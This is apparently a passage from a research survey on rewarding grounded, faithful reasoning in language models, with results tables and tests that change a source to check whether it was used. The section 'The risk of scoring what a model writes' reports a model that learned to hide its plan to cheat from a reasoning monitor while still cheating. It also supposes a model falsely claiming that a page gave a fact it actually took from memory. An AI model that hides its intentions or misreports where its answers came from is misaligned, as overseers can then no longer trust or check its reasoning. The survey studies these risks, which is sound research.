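Pham, Le and Luu then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer and then with an added reward from a model that scores the steps. The middle columns give the average support for the steps according to two judges, and the last column gives the score on questions about Wikipedia passages.

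| Model | Reward | Steps, Qwen judge | Steps, Gemma judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 67.7 | 68.2 | 17.7 |
| | Answer | 63.6 | 64.8 | 39.1 |
| | Answer and steps | 74.6 | 74.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B | None | 77.3 | 74.3 | 49.1 |
| | Answer | 77.7 | 75.6 | 53.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 78.7 | 76.2 | 55.2 |
| 8B | None | 78.3 | 78.4 | 53.2 |
| | Answer | 76.1 | 77.5 | 60.2 |
| | Answer and steps | 79.1 | 79.8 | 63.5 |

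The smallest model's steps got worse when training rewarded only the answer, but with the step reward they ended up better than they started. The 4-billion-parameter model's steps did not get worse under the answer-only reward. In the two larger models, the step reward raised support by only 1 to 2 points. The Qwen judge also helped label the data used to train the step scorer, so the Gemma column is more independent, although a smaller Gemma model helped with the labels too.

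Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, go further and reverse the direction of training for some individual sentences. An entailment checker gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Their method adds the average of these scores to the reward for a right answer. GRPO then computes one advantage for the whole answer, and the method flips its sign for any sentence where it would reinforce a contradicted claim or discourage a supported one. For example, a contradicted sentence gets −1.5 in an answer with an advantage of +1.5, and a supported sentence gets +1.5 in an answer with an advantage of −1.5.

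Sentences with a score of 0 keep the advantage of the whole answer. This is sensible for filler such as "Wait, let me check", but it also applies to invented claims that the evidence doesn't mention. If the page doesn't mention the architect, training makes "Victor Hugo designed it" more likely whenever the whole answer has a positive advantage.

Li and Ng's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.2% to 89.5%. Much of this gain could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, since the training included 8,000 mathematics problems scored only on their answers. A better comparison is with GRPO trained on the same data and rewarded only for right answers. Their method did better than GRPO on a mathematics test and on a test of recognising false answers, and its reasoning steps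 had more support at about the same length.

Their theoretical account of why answer rewards cause hallucination is less convincing. They say that the variance of the training updates becomes extremely high when the chance $p$ of a right answer is small. But their formula makes the variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches zero. The variance does grow relative to the square of the average update, with a ratio of $(1-p)/p$, or 99 when one answer in a hundred is right. This explains why learning is slow on hard questions, but not why a model would invent facts.

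### The risk of scoring what a model writes

All these rewards act on written reasoning, which people also read to find out how a model reached its answer. Training the reasoning can make it less reliable for that purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. They recommend against putting such strong pressure on written reasoning.

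A step reward could hide reliance on memory in the same way. "I remember that the tower opened in 1889" may be an honest account of where the date came from, but the step-level GRACE benchmark counts using outside knowledge as an error. A model trained to avoid such errors could stop relying on memory, or it could keep relying on it and write "The page gives 1889" instead. Both changes earn the same reward, but the second makes the model's written reasoning less honest.

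The model in OpenAI's experiment could avoid the penalty by keeping its plans out of its reasoning. A step checker, however, can compare the model's steps with the source, so if a model used to misquote a page and now quotes it correctly, anyone can confirm the improvement. Accurate notes are also useful to an agent because its reasoning shapes its next query. The danger is greatest for claims about the model's own process, because they can't be checked against a source. The experiments with step rewards did not measure whether unacknowledged use of memory increased.

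### Rewarding dependence directly

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward a causal connection directly. The connection was between a model's reasoning and its decision, rather than between a document and an answer, but the difficulty they ran into applies to both. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of these points.

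To test whether the model's decisions depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway and made the model decide. This changed 27.7% of its decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, this model chooses to speak almost every time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking, whatever the reasoning contained. The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is therefore a fairer measure of dependence than the 27.7% alone, because it shows how much the first half of the real reasoning helps to preserve the original decision.

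The reward, however, used the simpler test:

$$r=\mathbf 1[\text{decision correct}]\,(1+0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 when it depends on the rest of the reasoning and 1 when it doesn't.

After training, the gap was 0.080 with this reward and 0.046 with a reward for correct decisions alone. Repeating the training showed how little those two numbers mean:

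| Reward | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

The dependence reward has the higher average, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and Mendi and Bent draw no conclusion about which reward is better. None of the six runs reached the 0.126 that the model had before training. Mendi and Bent suggest that the reward failed because a policy can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning but not on its content. A reward that subtracted the effect of filler would remove that loophole, but they have not tried one.

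GRPO also had little to learn from, because all the sampled answers received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. More varied sampling cut this share to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at the same point.

Even before training, the reasoning contributed to the model's decision. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.63 of a classifier given only the conversation. By the end of the reasoning, the score was 0.98. Researchers could use a similar probe to check whether a search assistant remembers an answer before it opens any page. A positive result would show that the answer was available to the model, but not that the model used it.

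### Changing the source

The most direct way to test whether a model used a source is to change the source and ask again. For example, if a model answers "1889" and cites a page that gives that date, an evaluator can change the date on the page and repeat the question.

| Change | If the answer came from the page | If it came from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1889 with 1887 on the page | Changes to 1887 | Stays at 1889 |
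| Swap the page for one of equal length on another subject | The model declines or becomes less sure | Stays at 1889 |
| Add "1889" to the end of another page | The citation stays where it was | The citation may move |

Researchers use the first change, entity substitution, to create knowledge conflicts. The second is better than deleting the page, because an empty space in the prompt could itself alter the model's behaviour, much as missing reasoning did in Why2Speak. The second change also gives a finer measure if researchers compare the answer's probability with and without the page, as the CTRL-RAG reward does. The third is Wallat and colleagues' test, which concerns the citation more than the answer.

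An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. A model may take the date from the page, then give the same date from memory when the page is removed. It may also read the altered page, detect the error and correctly still answer 1889. Wallat and colleagues note that when a source is altered, a model whose citation is faithful may either change its statement or reach the same one by another route. Questions about invented or very recent facts avoid this problem because the model can't answer them from memory, but they can't show how it handles familiar facts.

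The tests also need a baseline, because some answers change after any edit. If altering the key date changes 45 answers in 100, and an equally small edit to an irrelevant sentence changes 5, the 40-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how often the date on the page determined the answer. Anyone can run this test on a model that accepts documents in its prompt, but assistants that fetch their own pages are harder to test from outside because the tester usually can't edit those pages.

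Trustworthy-Alignment already uses the first test as a reward. This strengthens the causal link between the source and the answer, but the trained model would also repeat bad advice from a source, such as putting glue on pizza.
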